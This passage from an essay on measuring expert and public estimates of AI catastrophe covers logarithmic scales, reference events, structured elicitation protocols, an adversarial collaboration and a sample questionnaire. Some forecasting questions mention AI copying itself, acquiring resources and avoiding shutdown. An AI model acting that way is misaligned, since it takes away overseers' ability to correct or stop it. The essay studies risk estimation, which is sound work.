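| Being dealt a royal flush | 1 in 650,000 | 5.8 |
| *Extinction from AI, answered as "1 in X"* | 1 in 30 million | 7.5 |
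| Winning the Powerball jackpot (early 2005 odds) | 1 in 121 million | 8.1 |

Ritchie wanted to help the public understand scientists' estimates, but a survey could use the same scale to collect them. In the post by Morris, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a reference event such as a lightning strike. A reader replied that respondents could first choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down, which doesn't require them to know how likely a lightning strike is.

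Comparisons of this kind have worked in other fields. In *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, Welsh and Begg (2018) describe a computer program that shows people pairs of values, from which they choose the one closer to the truth. The program starts with a range so wide that it must contain the true value, and gradually discards the values that a person's choices rule out. In four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods in which people gave numbers directly, and it produced more accurate best guesses. For a rare catastrophe, the program would need to draw values from a logarithmic scale, because about 99% of values drawn evenly between 0% and 100% would be above 1%.

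Reference points can also make the task more comfortable without making the answers better. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) needed thousands of probabilities from two cancer specialists. The specialists disliked a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1, and tended to space their marks to look neat. They much preferred a scale with more numbers and words such as "improbable", though their preference doesn't show that their answers were more accurate. They took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, while the researchers had placed it near 15%.

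People who don't know what to say may choose the middle of the scale, which is 50% on a percentage scale and about 1 in 32,000 on a logarithmic scale from certainty to 1 in a billion. Researchers can spread reference events across the whole logarithmic range so that they don't all suggest a tiny number, but they still have to decide where the range ends. They could test how much this choice matters by giving some people a scale that stops at 1 in a million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute has described low-probability forecasting as very little studied, and these proposals remain mostly untested.

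### Balanced lists and scenario menus

Support theory implies that listing ways a catastrophe could happen raises its judged probability, so a fair question should describe the safe outcomes just as fully. In the earlier invented example, doubling only the support for catastrophe raised its judged chance from 10% to 18%. Doubling the support for both sides gives 4/(4 + 36), which is 10% again.

Listing both disasters and safe outcomes cancels the distortion only if the two lists add support in the same proportion. Lists of equal length may not do this, since four vivid disasters may add more support than four dull successes, such as steady progress in safety testing. Researchers can check by giving another group neither list. If the two groups' medians differ, the lists may have biased the answers or reminded people of something important, and the comparison can't show which. Asking for one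 overall probability is also safer than having people divide 100% among the items. A person with no idea who divided it evenly among four disasters and four safe outcomes would put catastrophe at 50%.

Bouchard's criticism of the panel's three AI scenarios suggests a similar remedy. The list of scenarios could include one in which AI barely improves, as well as a "none of these" option. The explicit scenario matters more, because people pay too little attention to the possibilities a catch-all covers, as the Stanford doctors did with "none of the above".

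Naming stagnation may in turn lead respondents to give it more probability than it deserves, so half of them should see the list of scenarios without it. The researchers should also ask directly how probable each scenario is, since asking for colleagues' votes led the panel to confuse vote shares with probabilities.

### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method

Other fields have complete procedures for collecting expert judgments, which specify who answers, what they see and how to combine the results. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare several that health researchers use. (The first author is the health researcher Marta Soares, not Nate Soares.)

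A Delphi study, like the one by Saeri and colleagues, lets people revise their answers over several rounds. Between rounds, they see only anonymous summaries of the group's answers, so a famous or forceful colleague has less influence. Delphi studies often aim for consensus, which researchers have defined as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids having to define consensus by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and combining the answers mathematically.

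The IDEA protocol adds a discussion. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain the steps:

1. Each expert researches the question and privately answers it. For a single event, she gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then her best guess.
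2. The experts see how their answers compare and discuss them with a facilitator. They clear up different readings of the question and share evidence, but don't try to agree.
3. Each expert privately answers again.
4. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

Asking for the extremes first makes people consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. This should help because people usually give ranges that are too narrow. Welsh and Begg report that ranges people are 80% sure of typically contain the truth less than half the time. Hemming and colleagues also recommend holding back background information until after the first answers, since experts can anchor even on irrelevant figures. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on questions about natural resources whose answers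 could be checked. It found that combined answers almost always beat individual ones and that discussion improved both.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) seeks a shared answer. As the University of Sheffield's *Approaching uncertainty* describes it, the organisers collect the relevant evidence, experts make independent judgments, and a facilitator leads a discussion of their differences. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everyone. This works well when experts disagree about how to interpret the same data. It is less clear what the observer should believe about AI catastrophe, because that depends on whether she compares AI with earlier inventions or with a new species.

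Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives experts unequal weight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a low, middle and high value, and the true value should fall between the low and high values 90% of the time.

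Her answers receive two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible her results would be if her probabilities were right. With ten test questions, about one true value should fall outside her ranges. If five do, the chance of a result that bad is about 1 in 600, and her score is very low. Informativeness is higher when her ranges are narrower, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges. The organisers multiply the two scores to get her weight, and may give no weight to an expert who does badly enough.

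The evidence for weighting experts by performance is fairly good. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of this method from 2006 to 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, and performance weighting gave more accurate and more informative results overall than equal weighting.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) find no single best way to quantify existential risk, but want researchers in the field to use Delphi and related methods more. That seems right, since these methods expose misunderstandings and make experts give reasons. However, they don't remove a framing effect that everyone shares. Welsh and Begg point out that if a whole group has seen the same anchor, its average will be biased towards it. Thirty experts who all answer in percentages could go through three rounds of discussion without learning how much the scale had affected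 their answers. To find out, the organisers would have to give experts different formats in the first round and tell them so during the discussion.

### Test questions for unprecedented events

Cooke's method is easiest to use where outcomes are recorded regularly, because experts can be tested on past results. Researchers who wanted forecasts of antibiotic resistance tested their experts on ten resistance rates from earlier years, according to Marta Soares and colleagues. AI catastrophe has no earlier cases, so researchers would have to test people on something else and assume that the skill carries over.

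The result could then depend on which test questions are chosen. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts were less surprised than superforecasters by AI's benchmark scores, but superforecasters were more accurate on hydrogen prices and carbon removal. Test questions about AI would therefore give the experts more weight than questions about other technologies would. An average of the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 would be about 2.5% if the experts received 80% of the weight, and about 0.9% if they received 20%. *How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) includes a robustness check among its 13 steps, which here should mean reporting the result under several sets of test questions.

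Most test questions also have little to do with very small probabilities. An expert who gives good ranges for next year's benchmark scores hasn't shown that she can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. Morris describes a plan to test top forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. A computer could run such a world a million times and count the disasters. This would be a useful test of whether forecasters can handle small probabilities at all, but the results may not carry over to advanced AI, because nobody knows its rules the way designers know the rules of their simulation.

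### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 to find out why the tournament's participants had persuaded each other so little. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mainly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. In the study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

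The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite sides held video calls every two weeks and had to summarise each other's views. At the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
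|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

Some of the disagreement came from how catastrophe was defined. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. This is still a 32-fold difference, compared with roughly 170-fold for existential catastrophe.

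The participants and organisers came up with about 250 "cruxes", meaning nearer-term events that might change someone's estimate of the risk. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, 33 in total. Participants spent around ten minutes on each of these and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

The organisers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change her mind. If p is her current probability of catastrophe, it can be written as

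VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C)),

where D(q) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is zero if her estimate stays the same and grows as the new estimate q moves away from p. An event that would shock her scores low if she thinks it almost impossible, and so does a likely event that wouldn't affect her view.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer would be worth about 2% as much to her as learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The concerned group's better questions typically had about this much value.

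The questions explained little of the disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptics. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group's median probability was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the risk estimates of a typical pair from opposite sides by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

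Some of this was inevitable, because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean. If AI did show these abilities, most of the concerned group would worry more, but one person would cut her estimate from 60% to 3%, because she thought an AI that revealed them openly would probably be safe. Ten participants said they would raise their estimate of the risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, eight said they would lower it, and four said it would make no difference.

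The 5% figure applies to one question. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises together, and those responses might explain more of the gap. They also chose participants for their disagreement, so the result may not apply to experts in general.

Better questions may help a little. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and wrote 75 questions based on their answers. Eight superforecasters found the near-term ones nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But websites don't choose questions for this purpose, so the comparison set a low standard. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, was only 6.3% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause extinction.

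### Whether concreteness is a correction

If people think about AI catastrophe too abstractly, making it more concrete might correct their estimates, depending on which details become more concrete. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise stating the time, place and units in a question so that experts don't answer different ones. These details correct an ambiguity in the question, whether they raise or lower the estimates.

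Describing extinction more concretely may well lower forecasters' estimates. A reader of Morris's post calculated that reducing humanity to 5,000 people, the tournament's definition of extinction, means losing 99.99994% of the population. He guessed that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would be much more likely. If he is right, stating the percentage would lower their estimates.

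A story about how the disaster happens is harder to justify as a correction for abstraction, because the new estimate alone doesn't show whether the story revealed a possibility someone had missed or made one path seem too likely. The large replication also found that distance barely affects abstraction, so there is little to correct for.

Researchers could test whether detailed stories inflate probability estimates by giving two groups different stories. One group would read about a catastrophe and estimate its probability, while the other would read an equally detailed story about avoiding it and estimate the probability of that. If the average estimates added up to 130%, the stories would have inflated at least one of them. A total of 100% would show no sign of inflation, though both estimates could still be wrong. In an ordinary survey, researchers should ask people for an answer before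 they read any story and again afterward, and publish both sets of answers.

### A worked questionnaire

The following design combines these remedies for one question. Every respondent first reads the same definition:

> Think about the period from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2100. An AI catastrophe means that, over a span of five years or less, more than 10% of the people alive at its start die as a direct result of what AI systems do or how people use them.

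The survey then randomly assigns each person to one of four arms, which separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the examples.

| Arm | Wording | Reference events |
|---|---|---|
| A | "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe in this period? Answer as a percentage, with as many decimal places as you like." | None |
| B | Same as A | Six, as percentages |
| C | "What is the chance of an AI catastrophe in this period? Fill in X to give a 1-in-X chance, or tick 'impossible'." | None |
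| D | Same as C | Six, as "1 in X" |

The reference events are a coin landing heads (1 in 2), a double six (1 in 36), a stranger's birthday falling tomorrow (1 in 365), 13 heads in a row (1 in 8,192), lightning striking a given American this year (1 in 280,000) and 23 heads in a row (1 in 8.4 million). Each is 10 to 35 times less likely than the one before, so the examples don't cluster in one part of the range.

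Half of each arm also reads two lists, in random order:

> An AI catastrophe might happen because people lose control of AI systems, someone uses AI to cause a pandemic, AI helps start a major war, or for some other reason. It might not happen because safety methods work, governments restrict dangerous systems, AI progress slows down, or for some other reason.

This makes eight groups. With 1,600 respondents, each comparison between scales would have 800 people on each side and could reliably detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. An expert panel of 320 could detect a difference of about 0.31. If the experts' answers had a standard deviation of two powers of ten, that would be a fourfold change, so the panel could detect an effect similar in size to the one on the public.

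After recording the first answer, the survey asks further questions on the same scale, except for the last.

| Further question | What consistency requires |
|---|---|
| The chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 | No higher than the first answer |
| The chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | No lower than the first answer |
| The chance that AI kills more than 90% of people in the same way by 2100 | No higher than the first answer |
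| The probability of five futures for AI in 2030 (little better than in 2026, slow progress, moderate progress, rapid progress, none of these), and the risk under each | The five probabilities add up to 100%, and the average risk, weighted by them, equals the first answer |
| The original question on the other scale | The same probability as the first answer |

Suppose someone gives the five futures probabilities of 10%, 30%, 35%, 20% and 5%, and risks of 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 8% and 4%. Her weighted average is 3.2%. If her first answer was 1%, the survey shows her:

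> You gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Your answers about AI in 2030 imply a 3.2% chance. Please change any answers you think are wrong, or leave them as they are.

If a respondent's answers on the two scales differ by more than a factor of two, the survey shows her each answer converted to the other scale, with a similar message. It keeps her original answers and any revisions.

The researchers should decide how to report the results before they collect any data. For each of the eight groups, they should publish the median first answer, the range that covers the middle half of first answers, and the share of people who answered 0% or "impossible". They should report revised answers separately, with the number of people who contradicted themselves and whether those people revised their answers up or down. A reasonable rule would be to give a single headline figure only if the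 highest group median is less than three times the lowest.

Imagine that the lists made no difference and the four arms gave these medians:

| Scale | No reference events | Six reference events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | 1% |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The headline should then be that estimates ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 2%, depending on the scale and the examples. The report could add that changing the scale lowered the median by a factor of 40 without examples and 500 with them. If most people settled on between 0.1% and 1% after comparing their own two answers, that range would also be worth publishing to show how they resolved the conflict. It shouldn't replace the wider range, because people may have just picked a number halfway between their two answers.
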